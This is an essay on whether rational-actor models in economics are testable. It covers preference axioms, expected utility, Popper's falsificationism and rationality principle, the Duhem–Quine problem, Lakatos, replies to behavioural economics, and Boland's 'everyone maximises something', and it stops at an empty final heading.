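# Are rational-actor models in economics testable, or do they work as ideology?

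## What economists assume when they assume rational choice

Neoclassical economics is the approach that most university economics courses teach. Its practitioners explain prices, wages and output as the joint result of many separate choices. They explain each choice with the rational-actor model, in which the agent (the person or firm choosing) takes the option they rank highest among those available, given their beliefs. Economists have applied this model to grocery shopping, but also to layoffs, divorce and the spacing of births.

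The rational-choice model has had critics for as long as it has existed. Some say experiments have refuted it, while others say no experiment could, or that it lasts because it makes market society look reasonable. The same claim cannot be both refuted and irrefutable, so the critics and the economists who answer them must be discussing more than one claim.

### The neoclassical school and its disputed name

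In his entry on neoclassical economics for the online library Econlib, the Duke University economist E. Roy Weintraub describes the framework through decisions "at the margin", meaning decisions about one unit more or less. A buyer keeps buying a good until the gain from one more unit equals what she must give up to get it. A firm hires until the cost of one more worker equals the value of what that worker would produce. If buyers want more cars than manufacturers want to make, the price rises, some buyers drop out, and some producers come in, until the gap closes and the market reaches equilibrium.

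According to Weintraub, neoclassical economics assumes that people have rational preferences among outcomes, that individuals maximise utility and firms maximise profits, and that people act independently on full and relevant information. By this standard, a theory that explains layoffs by the firm's balance of costs and benefits is neoclassical, while one that explains them by managers' changing tastes for certain kinds of employee is not.

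Foley (2004) recounts in *The Strange History of the Economic Agent* that the classical economists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, from Adam Smith to Karl Marx, built their theories around the social classes of workers, capitalists and landowners. They treated a thrifty worker or a spendthrift capitalist as an exception of no theoretical interest. Neoclassical writers merged the classes into a single figure who makes choices, the consumer. Their explanations therefore depended far more on an account of how individuals choose, which is one reason that account is so disputed.

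The American economist Thorstein Veblen seems to have coined the term "neoclassical", and many of the economists it describes do not accept it. Arnsperger and Varoufakis (2006), in *What is Neoclassical Economics?*, complain that such economists deny belonging to any school and claim simply to be doing scientific economics. Their definition has three parts: explanation starts from the individual; everything an individual does is a means of satisfying preferences; and the theorist assumes that behaviour has reached an equilibrium without showing how it would get there. They deliberately leave out greed and perfect information. They point out that models with ill-informed, generous or badly calculating agents are now common, and that a critic who attacks selfishness will be told the profession moved on long ago. That seems right, and it suggests that Weintraub's assumption of full information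 describes the older textbook core.

*What is this 'school' called neoclassical economics?* doubts that anyone needs the label, since mathematical modelling already distinguishes the mainstream from its rivals. Still, Weintraub and his opponents agree that the core of neoclassical economics is individuals who optimise and outcomes that the theorist describes as equilibria. The dispute over rationality is about the assumption that individuals optimise.

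### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a particular person ranks one thing against another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher but may not much like either. Economists use the word more broadly than ordinary speakers do. In everyday talk, a man can prefer to stay in bed but get up anyway because he promised to help a friend move house. An economist would say that he preferred to get up, because his ranking reflects the promise. In this usage, a person's preferences reflect everything that influences his choice except his beliefs and the limits on what he can do.

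Economists usually impose two conditions on a ranking.

- **Completeness.** For any two options x and y, the person ranks x at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x, or both, in which case she is indifferent. A customer who can compare any two dishes on a menu has complete preferences over the menu.
- **Transitivity.** If she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z. If she likes soup better than salad and salad better than pasta, she likes soup better than pasta.

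Completeness and transitivity are both stronger assumptions than they look. Many people could not say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a customer who knows she wants the soup has no need to rank the other dishes. The same entry includes an old puzzle about transitivity. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who takes her coffee black cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If her preferences were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

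The best-known argument that rationality requires transitive preferences is the "money pump". Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she considers an improvement. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with the stamp she brought and thirty cents less. The argument works only if she is willing to pay at every step regardless of what has already happened, and a real collector might catch on. More importantly, the argument is about how people ought to choose, so it doesn't show that people's actual preferences are never circular.

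If a person's ranking of a finite set of options is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it. A utility function u is any assignment of numbers such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y. If she ranks soup above salad and salad above pasta, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 90, 7 and 0. (With infinitely many options, economists add a continuity condition, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking.) This utility is called ordinal because the numbers show only the order of the options. "She maximised her utility" therefore means only that she took an option that none of the others outranked. It does not imply that she was pursuing something called utility or acting out of self-interest.

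Risk calls for more. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with her hands free has a utility of 10 for her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 8, and getting soaked has 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and carrying it has 8, so she carries it. If the chance is 10 per cent, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so she leaves it.

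The order of the outcomes no longer settles the choice by itself. If the 8 were a 5, the order would be the same, but she would leave the umbrella at home even when the chance of rain was 30 per cent. The number is 8 because she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. The numbers for the best and worst outcomes are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a temperature scale. Once they are chosen, her attitudes to gambles determine the rest.

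Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to derive such numbers from preferences. The derivation needs an extra condition called independence. If two gambles differ in only one prize, the person must prefer the gamble with the prize she prefers. Someone who would rather have a bicycle than a toaster must also prefer a raffle ticket for the bicycle to an otherwise identical ticket for the toaster.

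### From pleasure to ranking

Utility originally meant a quantity of feeling. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, held that the value of a pleasure to a person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Jevons adopted this list in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), called economics "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain" and compared the laws of exchange to the equilibrium of a lever. Carl Menger in Austria and Léon Walras in Lausanne developed related theories around the same time. Histories usually present all three as believers in cardinal utility, under which a person can rank differences between utilities as well as the utilities themselves. Moscati, in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, shows that they wanted something stronger, a unit that would let them express one satisfaction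 as a multiple of another, as we do with lengths, but they never found one. Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that, without an accurate way to measure pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on that basis in 1934, and four years later Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone.

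Palacio-Vera (2025), in *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics*, finds no theory of rationality in Jevons or in Hicks and Allen, and dates the idea to Lionel Robbins and Samuelson in the 1930s and 1940s, who used it to mean that a person's preferences are consistent. Palacio-Vera also identifies two limits on the scope of economics that later economists dropped. Jevons confined it to "the lowest rank of feelings", roughly bodily wants and discomforts, and Pareto confined it to actions that people repeat so often that experience corrects their false beliefs. But Palacio-Vera also quotes a passage from the same book by Jevons that attributes utility to anything a person is found to desire and labour for, without limiting it to material wants.

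### Three claims and one tip

A woman on a long drive eats alone at a restaurant in a town she will never visit again. The bill is forty dollars, and she leaves an eight-dollar tip. Whether the tip was rational, as economists use the word, depends on which of three claims the economist is making.

Payoff maximisation is the claim that people maximise a reward the observer can specify in advance, usually their own money. A diner's tip at a roadside restaurant she will not visit again conflicts with this claim. She has already eaten, the tip cannot get her better service next time, and a smaller one would have left her richer. A defender may look for a hidden return. Perhaps she expects to come back, or a client of hers was sitting at the next table. An observer can check these claims about her beliefs and circumstances. If they are false, payoff maximisation has failed in this case, though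 it might still do well elsewhere. The claim that firms maximise profit is of the same type, but a diner's tip does not show how firms set prices.

Unrestricted utility maximisation is the claim that people maximise something, with no limit on what it may be. Suppose a traveller leaves a waiter an eight-dollar tip. She may care about the waiter's income, want to avoid feeling mean afterwards, or like to think of herself as a person who tips. Any of these motives would fit the claim, but the claim fits any other amount equally well, so no tip could count as evidence against it. If she had left nothing, we could say she valued the eight dollars more than the waiter's goodwill, and if she had left a hundred, we could say she was feeling lavish.

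Consistency is the claim that a person's choices fit together as if they came from one stable ranking. Her tip alone can't test this, because any single choice sits at the top of some ranking. But suppose that on three evenings, after much the same meal and service, the card terminal offers her a choice of only two tips each time. She chooses eight dollars over four on the first evening, four over nothing on the second, and nothing over eight on the third. Unless she is indifferent among all three amounts, no single ranking can produce that pattern. Concluding that she is inconsistent also requires assuming that her tastes did not change between evenings. This is an auxiliary assumption, meaning a further assumption without which the theory yields no prediction.

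A person can be consistent whether or not she is generous. Someone who never tips and someone who always tips half the bill can both be consistent. Anyone who always maximises her own money is also consistent, at least where the sums are certain, but many consistent people don't always maximise their own money.

Consistency is harder to distinguish from unrestricted utility maximisation, because economists use the same phrase for both. If a person's choices are consistent, some utility function fits them, so "she maximises a utility function" may mean only that her choices are consistent. That claim has content, as the three evenings show, but it loses that content if the theorist lets the function change from meal to meal, or decides only after each meal what she must have been maximising.

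Much of the argument about rational choice switches between these three meanings. A critic cites tipping as proof that people are not rational maximisers. An economist replies that the diner evidently gets satisfaction from tipping, and the critic answers that on those terms nothing could count as irrational. The critic's example is good evidence against payoff maximisation, but the economist's reply defends only unrestricted utility maximisation. Neither has observed enough of the diner's choices to judge whether they are consistent.

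To judge whether the rational-actor model is testable, we therefore have to ask of each of its claims what observation would count against it, and whether anyone has made that observation. We also have to ask why the model has survived. Weintraub writes in the Econlib entry that neoclassical economists do not treat their fundamental assumptions as open to discussion, and compares the standing of dissenters in English-speaking economics departments to that of flat-earthers among geographers. That confidence might come from successful predictions, convenience, the prestige of mathematics, or the political causes to which Arnsperger and Varoufakis attribute the school's dominance.

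## Falsifiability, and Popper's exception for rationality

Economists who ask what observation would count against a theory are usually following Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), he proposed that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it rules out a black swan.

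Popper relied on an asymmetry between proof and disproof. However many white swans we see, the next one may be black, but a single black swan shows that the general claim is false. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens:

- If theory T is true, we will observe e.
- We do not observe e.
- Therefore T is false.

But if we do observe e, T may still be false, since another theory may also predict e. Popper therefore wanted scientists to look for ways their theories fail. The economist D. Wade Hands (1993) explains in *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology* that scientists should propose a bold theory, test the consequence that looks least likely to be true, and replace the theory if it fails. If it passes, they may accept it, but only provisionally.

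Popper saw a theory's ability to explain everything as a weakness. *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* (Ostapiuk, 2024) repeats Popper's best-known example, in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life to save a child. A follower of Freud could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither act could count against Freud's theory. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied a risky prediction that Arthur Eddington checked during the 1919 eclipse.

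Payoff maximisation and consistency appear to meet this standard, since each rules out some pattern of tipping. Unrestricted utility maximisation rules out none, which is why the economist Geoffrey Hodgson calls it unfalsifiable. But even the diner's tip counted against payoff maximisation only if we assume that she stood to gain nothing from it later.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Scientists can rarely get a prediction out of a theory alone. They need auxiliary assumptions as well, and if the prediction fails, the fault may lie with any of them. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. If A stands for all the auxiliary assumptions together, the argument becomes:

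- If T and A are both true, we will observe e.
- We do not observe e.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

Suppose a bakery employs ten people at $12 an hour, and the government introduces a minimum wage of $13. An economist wants to test the claim that the bakery maximises profit. On its own, this claim implies only that the bakery will employ someone if she brings in more than she adds to its costs. To predict what happens to employment, the economist also assumes that:

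- the bakery can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage;
- each extra worker brings in less than the one before;
- demand for bread and the price of flour stay the same;
- the bakery obeys the law, and the economist counts its staff correctly.

On these assumptions, the bakery would have kept hiring at $12 until another worker was not worth the wage. The tenth worker was therefore barely worth $12, and at $13 she will lose her job.

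A year later the bakery employs twelve people. Something in the economist's reasoning was false, but the result doesn't show what. Perhaps the bakery doesn't maximise profit, and the owner hired two cousins. Perhaps people started eating more bread. Or perhaps the bakery could never hire as many people as it liked at $12, because it is the only large employer in an isolated town and has to raise everyone's pay by 50 cents to attract one more person. An eleventh worker would then have cost it $12.50 plus 50 cents for each of the other ten, or $17.50 an hour. If she would have brought in $16, the bakery was right not to hire her. Once the law requires it to pay everyone $13, she adds only $13 to the wage bill, and so does a twelfth worker who would bring in $15, so the bakery hires both. With one auxiliary assumption changed, profit maximisation predicts the rise in employment that seemed to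 refute it.

According to Hands, this problem is harder for economists than for physicists. Some of economists' auxiliary assumptions are false, such as the assumption that buyers can divide every good as finely as they like. Others are impossible to refute, such as the assumption that returns eventually diminish, which doesn't specify when. Economists also disagree about what they have observed, for instance whether a man without a job is "really" involuntarily unemployed. And a test can change the conditions it depends on. If a central bank expands the money supply to see what happens to prices, people may change their expectations, and the same experiment would then give a different result the next time.

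The predictions themselves are often weak. Hands points out that an economic theory can frequently predict only whether something will rise or fall, not by how much. The prediction about the bakery was of this kind. A correct prediction that employment will fall supports a theory much less than a correct prediction that it will fall by 4 per cent, because a guess about the direction would often be right too.

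Popper's answer to the Duhem–Quine problem, as Hands (2001) summarises it in *Reflection without Rules*, is that scientists should agree to treat the auxiliary assumptions as settled for the time being and blame the theory when a prediction fails. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that if scientists may take these assumptions for granted to refute a theory, they may also do so to confirm one, and Popper loses his reason for seeking only refutations.

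### Rescuing a theory

Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be a way to avoid ever giving up a theory. Popper called any change made to protect a theory from contrary evidence immunisation, and he worried about changes that add no new testable prediction. A scientist can immunise a theory by adding a special assumption for the awkward case, doubting the competence of whoever reported the result, or redefining terms, as when someone who believes all ravens are black says that a white one isn't a raven. Marx had expected revolution in the most advanced capitalist countries. When it came in Russia instead, Popper accused Marx's followers of reinterpreting the theory so that no event could count against it.

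But a ban on all such rescues would have ruled out one of astronomy's great successes. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Astronomers could have declared Newton refuted, but the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and worked out where it must be. In 1846 astronomers looked there and found Neptune.

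Popper concluded that a rescue is legitimate if scientists can test it independently of the failure it was meant to explain. Le Verrier's planet met this condition because anyone with a good enough telescope could look for it, and a planet proposed in this way may not exist. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never confirmed it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

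*Introduction to Falsificationism*, a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, raises a difficulty for Popper's rule. If no telescope of the day had been strong enough to show Neptune, astronomers who followed the rule strictly would have had to give up Newton's theory rather than assume a planet that was really there. Ostapiuk reads Popper as asking only for a test that is possible in principle, which would have let Le Verrier keep his hypothesis that the planet existed. This reading makes the rule more lenient, since a theorist can defend a theory for decades by pointing to a test that nobody can carry out.

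The bakery's defender can meet the stricter version. If the bakery is the only large employer in town, a local directory will show it, and the bakery's records should show that it had to raise pay whenever it expanded. An economist who says only that the owner must have had her reasons hasn't given us anything we can check.

### Economists who preach falsification

Terence Hutchison brought these ideas into economics in *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory* (1938). Mark Blaug, their most persistent advocate, complained that economists endorse falsification in principle but almost never practise it. He called this "innocuous falsificationism". He granted that economists do plenty of empirical work, but said they are too often content to show that the world fits their predictions, which he compared to "playing tennis with the net down". In the 1992 edition of his survey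 *The Methodology of Economics*, he examined demand theory, international trade, human capital and the economics of the family, among other fields, and concluded that all of them fell short to some degree. He was at least as critical of Marxian and radical economics.

Hardly anyone disputes Blaug's description. Hands (1985), in *Karl Popper and Economic Methodology*, reports that most economists admit their theories fail "miserably" by Popper's standards, but they disagree about whether the fault lies with the theories or the standards. Hands thinks following Popper strictly would eliminate nearly all existing economic theory, with no guarantee that anything better would replace it. Popper never managed to show that theories that survive severe tests are closer to the truth than those that don't. This matters in economics because economists must often choose between two theories that have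 both failed some test. The methodologist Bruce Caldwell also argued that strict falsificationism is of little use to economists.

Blaug's complaint still has some force, because economists who reject the rule that one failure refutes a theory should still explain which failures would count against it.

### Popper's flustered driver

When Popper turned to social science, he recommended something that looks very different. In *The Rationality Principle* (1967) he compared social explanations to a model of lunar eclipses made from a lamp, a little wooden earth and a little wooden moon. The model shows how the bodies are arranged, but to explain how they move we need Newton's laws. A social scientist likewise builds a model of a typical situation, which includes the aims of the people in it, what they know, and the means open to them. To get from the situation to an action, she adds what Popper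 called the rationality principle: people always act appropriately to the situation they are in. He called the whole method situational analysis. Applied to the bakery, it runs:

- The bakery wants profit, and a new law has made an eleventh worker cheaper to add.
- In that situation, the appropriate thing to do is to hire her.
- People always act appropriately to their situation.
- Therefore the bakery hires her.

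Popper said he arrived at situational analysis by generalising from economic theory, which explains its resemblance to economics. Blaug (1985), in *Comment On D. Wade Hands, "Karl Popper and Economic Methodology"*, called it "our old neoclassical friend", the model of individuals maximising subject to constraints.

Popper described the rationality principle as "almost empty", because the model of the situation contains nearly all the information. Yet he thought the principle was false, not true by definition, because a universal law with exceptions is false. His example of an exception was a flustered driver desperately trying to park where there is no space, who is not acting appropriately to his situation.

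Popper nevertheless advised social scientists to blame the model rather than the principle when a theory fails, chiefly because they will learn more that way. We already know that people sometimes act inappropriately, so another demonstration would teach us little, whereas discovering that a bakery has no rivals for its staff tells us something about the town. He also believed that the principle is usually close to the truth, so when a theory fails badly, most of the fault probably lies elsewhere. He thought that replacing the principle would invite arbitrariness. As Lagueux (1993) explains in *Popper and the Rationality Principle*, people can act inappropriately in any number of ways, and a theorist could pick a different one for each case. Finally, Popper noted that a test compares whole theories, so if two rival theories both contain the principle, a result that favours one over the other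 gives no reason to drop the principle.

Some of these reasons are weaker now. Behavioural economists, who bring psychology into economics, have since proposed specific departures from rational choice, for example that people give extra weight to immediate rewards. A theorist can apply the same departure to saving, dieting and smoking, and can turn out to be wrong. Such theories are not arbitrary, and they let economists compare rival theories that make different assumptions about choice.

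The sharper complaint is that Popper contradicted himself. In 1985 Hands argued that Popper's philosophy of social science "was not Popperian", in the words of an *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy*. Popper told natural scientists to treat the auxiliary assumptions as settled and blame the theory when a prediction fails, but he told social scientists to protect the general law and blame everything else. He had also used falsifiability to exclude Marx and Freud from science, and Hands asks how he could condemn them for failing to do what, by his own account, even the best social science doesn't do. Popper's 1967 essay makes this more awkward, because it cites Freud as a practitioner of situational analysis who explained a neurosis as the best way out a child could see. Blaug, who wanted to hold economists to Popper's rules, later conceded that Popper's defence of rational choice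 "will not wash" by those rules.

Hands argues that theories built on the rationality principle are either unfalsifiable or false, depending on what "appropriate" means. If it covers whatever people do, nobody could ever violate the principle. If it means something stricter, people will sometimes violate it.

Popper seems to have leaned toward each view at different times. *Popper's 'Rationality Principle' reconsidered* (Palacio-Vera and Ayala, 2016) traces a long dispute over two versions of the principle. The first is that people act appropriately to the situation as it is, a claim the flustered driver refutes. In the second, they act appropriately to the situation as they see it. Popper extended this version even to a madman, whose actions may suit his own mistaken view. The philosopher Robert Nadeau concluded that this subjective version is irrefutable. We can always attribute to someone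 a belief that makes his action sensible.

Lagueux offers the fullest defence. On his reading, Popper always meant a principle that is empirical, false, and true in most cases, and the appeal to how people see things does not make it empty. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car and collides with a cyclist he hadn't noticed has acted appropriately given what he saw. But Lagueux pictures the flustered driver forcing his car into a gap he can see is too small, which is inappropriate even to the situation as he sees it. If that is right, people can violate the subjective version of the principle too. Popper's advice to keep the principle is then a decision about method, and he can give it without believing the principle is true. Scientists make a comparable decision when they prefer the more falsifiable of two equally successful theories.

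Lagueux concedes that the driver may be letting off steam, in which case his manoeuvres suit his purpose, and that the line between the driver and the pedestrian is much harder to draw than Popper supposed. He also objects to the argument that the principle is nearly true. It may be nearly true across many cases, but the description of the driver's situation could be correct, and then only the principle could be at fault. Other defenders, including Mark Notturno and Boudewijn de Bruin, treat the principle as a rule of method, roughly an instruction to explain what people do by their reasons. Popper resisted this and insisted that the principle was part of every testable social theory, or nearly every one. *Popper's Conception of the Rationality Principle in the Social Sciences* calls Popper's arguments for the principle's status "quite weak".

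Lagueux probably clears Popper of plain contradiction, but if economists never count a failure against the rationality principle, they can't count a success in its favour. They may learn a great deal about bakeries without finding out whether people choose rationally. This policy also makes most sense where the situation is uncertain, as it usually is in a town or a market. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the options and payoffs and can check that participants have understood them, so there is much less in the model that could be wrong.

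### Lakatos and the protected core

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher and a colleague of Popper's in London, thought that scientists constantly shield their central ideas and are often right to do so. In his view every theory is "born refuted", with some evidence against it from the start, so Popper's rule would leave science with no theories. He proposed judging research programmes, which are whole series of theories that share basic assumptions. Researchers in a programme agree not to question these assumptions, which he called the hard core. When predictions fail, they adjust a protective belt of more specific theories and auxiliary assumptions. For example, Newton's laws were part of a hard core, and the number of planets was part of the belt.

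Lakatos allowed researchers to change the belt as often as they liked, but judged them by what the changes produced. A programme makes theoretical progress if each change leads researchers to predict a novel fact, and empirical progress if some of those predictions turn out to be right. Adding a planet to account for Uranus's orbit achieved both kinds of progress. Assuming a single large employer to account for the bakery would also achieve both if economists then predicted, for example, that modest minimum wages raise employment mainly in towns with one big employer, and found that they do.

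In 1985 Weintraub applied this scheme to economics, his own field. He listed six propositions in its hard core, including the assumptions about preferences, optimisation and full information in his Econlib account of neoclassical economics. He wrote that to ask whether anyone could falsify the most abstract mathematical model of the core was "to be confused". He argued that economists should test the applied theories in the belt, such as demand theory and human capital theory, and judged that these were making progress. His critics replied that the applied theories have little connection with the core, and that he counted results as progress even though they were not novel facts in Lakatos's sense.

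Hands reviewed the many studies of this kind and found that, in those that used "novel fact" strictly, economists had rarely predicted one. The few good cases are a small part of what economists regard as their main advances. They more often count it as progress to explain a familiar fact in a new way, or with fewer assumptions, and Hands thinks they are entitled to. That may be so, but it is a much easier standard than predicting something nobody knew about, as astronomers did with Neptune.

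Lakatos allows economists to protect the assumption that people optimise, but judges them by what they can predict as a result. He set no deadline, however. Researchers may stay with a programme that has stopped producing novel facts in the hope that it will recover, so a defender of neoclassical economics can always ask for more time.

### Neoclassical replies to behavioural economics

Ostapiuk asks whether neoclassical economists have followed Popper's rules in answering behavioural economists such as Richard Thaler, who have argued since the 1980s that people calculate badly, care about others and lack willpower. According to Ostapiuk, neoclassical economists have mostly responded in two ways. First, they attribute apparent mistakes to limits on time, memory and attention, and argue that people still do the best they can within those limits. Second, they redefine rationality as pursuing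 one's goals effectively, whatever those goals are, and utility as whatever people pursue. On this view, an alcoholic is irrational only if he sets out to buy vodka and buys apple juice instead.

These replies let economists absorb much of the criticism. They now write utility functions for people who overvalue the present or care about fairness. They have been less receptive to Herbert Simon's argument, made in the 1950s, that people "satisfice", taking an option that is good enough, instead of optimising. Ostapiuk infers that the mainstream accepts psychology only where it leaves optimisation intact. Other writers attribute more of this pattern to mathematics, since the behavioural models that succeeded were also the ones economists could write in their usual notation. The two explanations are hard to separate, because optimising models are easier to write that way.

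Ostapiuk grants that economists changed their definitions partly to solve problems within the theory, such as the lack of any unit for measuring pleasure, and not merely to escape refutation. The broader definitions also let them study crime, marriage and addiction. Popper himself tolerated some untestable ideas, and valued ancient atomism because a testable theory eventually grew out of it. But Ostapiuk argues that economics has moved in the opposite direction, from definite claims about perfect rationality to claims that nothing could contradict. By this account, a heroin addict maximises her utility whether she takes the drug or abstains. He concludes that economists' replies look ad hoc by Popper's standards and serve mainly to preserve optimisation. He adds that Popper would have been an uneasy ally for the behavioural economists, since Popper opposed basing social science on psychology.

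The verdict seems right for replies that only change the meaning of a word, but it is too sweeping for all the replies neoclassical economists have made. Ostapiuk contends that they can always deny inconsistency because they look at what people choose and ignore what people say. A man who says he wants to eat well and then walks into McDonald's has made only one choice. But choices can conflict with one another, as they did over the three evenings of tipping, and economists can see that conflict without considering what people say.

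His main example of immunisation, the theory of rational addiction that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, also has more empirical content than he allows. Becker and Murphy assumed that addicts look ahead and that their underlying preferences are stable. If so, a smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost much more next year should start cutting down now, because smoking today will make her want more cigarettes when they are expensive. Cigarette sales between the announcement of a price rise and the rise itself would be evidence for or against this prediction.

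## Whether any behaviour at all can count as maximising utility

If a heroin addict maximises her utility whether she takes the drug or abstains, it is hard to think of anything she could do that would not maximise it. The British historian Thomas Macaulay made a similar complaint in 1829 about the doctrine that people always act from self-interest. If self-interest covers every motive, he wrote, the doctrine means "only that men, if they can, will do as they choose", but if it leaves any motive out, the doctrine is false. Hudík quotes the passage in *Macaulay's Problem* and finds that economists still have no agreed answer.

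The modern charge against utility theory has four steps:

1. Nobody can observe utility.
2. An economist can describe any act as serving some goal.
3. So no act can contradict the claim that people maximise utility.
4. So the claim explains nothing.

The charge is correct about any single act. It goes wrong in moving from single acts to everything a person does.

### Utility that nobody can see

Dietrich and List (2012) argue that preferences are real mental phenomena and that choices are evidence for them, just as physicists test theories about electrons they can't see. Many economists instead follow Samuelson and treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. Several philosophers have recently defended that view, though Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that their defences fail. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had objected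 to it much earlier. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complained that economists explain behaviour by preferences "which are in turn defined only by behavior". If "she preferred the soup" means only that a customer ordered the soup, her preference can't explain her order.

An economist who accepts Samuelson's view can still make predictions that might fail. Physicists measure the charge of the electron in one experiment and use that figure to predict the result of another. In the same way, an economist can work out a customer's ranking from some of her choices and use it to predict her other choices. The theory has no content only if he is free to assign her a new ranking for every choice.

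### Explaining away an inconsistency

Hodgson's *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012) gives the fullest version of the charge. He holds that experiments have falsified payoff maximisation. For instance, people turn down free money when they think someone has divided a sum unfairly. Some economists, including Ken Binmore, reply that people come close to maximising payoffs if the stakes are high enough and they have time to learn the game.

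Hodgson thinks that no experiment could falsify the claim that people maximise utility, because utility can depend on anything. He shows how a defender could explain away several awkward results:

- Offered either $10 for certain or a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, some people take the $10, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. The defender says that they dislike risk.
- A diner chooses steak over fish on one visit to a restaurant and fish over steak on the next. Perhaps she saw a television report about mad cow disease in between.
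- Someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The defender points out that she met Z twice, at different moments. If we call the two versions Z₁ and Z₂, she chose X over Y, Y over Z₁, and Z₂ over X, which is no longer a circle.

Hodgson expresses the general point as U = f(X, E), where U is a person's utility, X is what she consumes and E is everything else about her surroundings. Even if f never changes, something in E always does, if only the time of day, so conflicting choices of X never prove that she failed to maximise U. Hodgson concludes that such conflicts cannot disprove either unrestricted utility maximisation or the assumption that people choose consistently.

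The gamble is a poor example because expected utility theory does not require people to maximise expected money, so the defender has nothing to explain away. If someone's utility is the square root of the sum she receives, $10 gives her a utility of about 3.2 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.6, so she should take the $10. The theory rules out only certain patterns of choice across several gambles.

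The trick with Z₁ and Z₂ is more serious, but it saves the theory from refutation only by giving up prediction. If a few minutes' difference turns Z into a new option, we can't use a person's past choices to predict her next one. To predict anything, a defender of the theory has to say in advance which differences matter, and once he has done so, people can turn out to be inconsistent.

He can also look for evidence that a difference mattered. In the restaurant example, he can check whether there was a report about mad cow disease, whether the diner saw it, and whether others who saw it also gave up steak. Sen points to a more ordinary difficulty, that people like variety. An economist testing a diner's consistency should therefore compare whole sequences of dinners, but the longer the sequence, the more likely the diner's tastes are to have changed along the way.

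### "Everyone maximises something"

In a 1981 article, the economist Lawrence Boland reached Hodgson's conclusion by logic alone. He started from Popper's point that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. The reverse is true of "there is a black swan", which one black swan proves and no number of white swans refutes. Boland observed that "everyone maximises something" combines an "all" with a "some". We can't prove it, because we can't examine everyone. To refute it with a man who seems to maximise nothing, a critic would have to rule out every possible goal he might have.

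Boland denied that this makes the claim a tautology, a statement that is true because of its form. In *The Principles of Economics* (1992) he gives the example "I am here or I am not here", which we can't imagine being false. We can imagine people who maximise nothing, so the claim that everyone maximises something may be false, but nobody could show that it is. Boland called the claim metaphysical, meaning that economists have put it beyond question for the purposes of their research, much as the researchers Lakatos described protect their hard core. Many readers took Boland's article as a defence of neoclassical economics, but Hodgson (2003) thinks the article works better as a criticism.

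However, a claim that joins an "all" to a "some" can sometimes be refuted. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) gives this example: everyone brought up outside a clinic breathed in, during their first year, some pollutant that makes people completely bald by the age of twenty-five. A thirty-year-old with a full head of hair who was brought up outside a clinic would refute the claim.

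Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, shows more exactly where Boland went wrong. He borrows a formula from Herbert Simon: there is some number k such that y = kx in every observation. Suppose y is the price of a bag of cherries at a market stall and x is its weight. The formula then means that the stall charges one price per kilo. If a two-kilo bag costs $6 and a three-kilo bag costs $12, the formula is false, even though it begins with "there is some number". But if we change the order and claim that for every bag there is some price per kilo that gives its cost, no observation could refute the claim, because we can pick $3 for the first bag and $4 for the second.

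Boland's sentence has the same two readings:

- For each person, there is one utility function that fits all her choices.
- For each choice a person makes, there is some utility function that fits it.

On the first reading, the sentence is a claim that choices are consistent. No utility function fits the diner's three evenings of tipping, because it would need u(8) > u(4) ≥ u(0) ≥ u(8), which is impossible. On the second reading, the sentence is only a claim of unrestricted utility maximisation, and Boland is right that nobody could refute it. He also doubted that anyone could construct a convincing test of the first reading, because so many things affect a real purchase. That may be so, but it is a practical problem, unrelated to the words "all" and "some".

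### Glitch and the last apple

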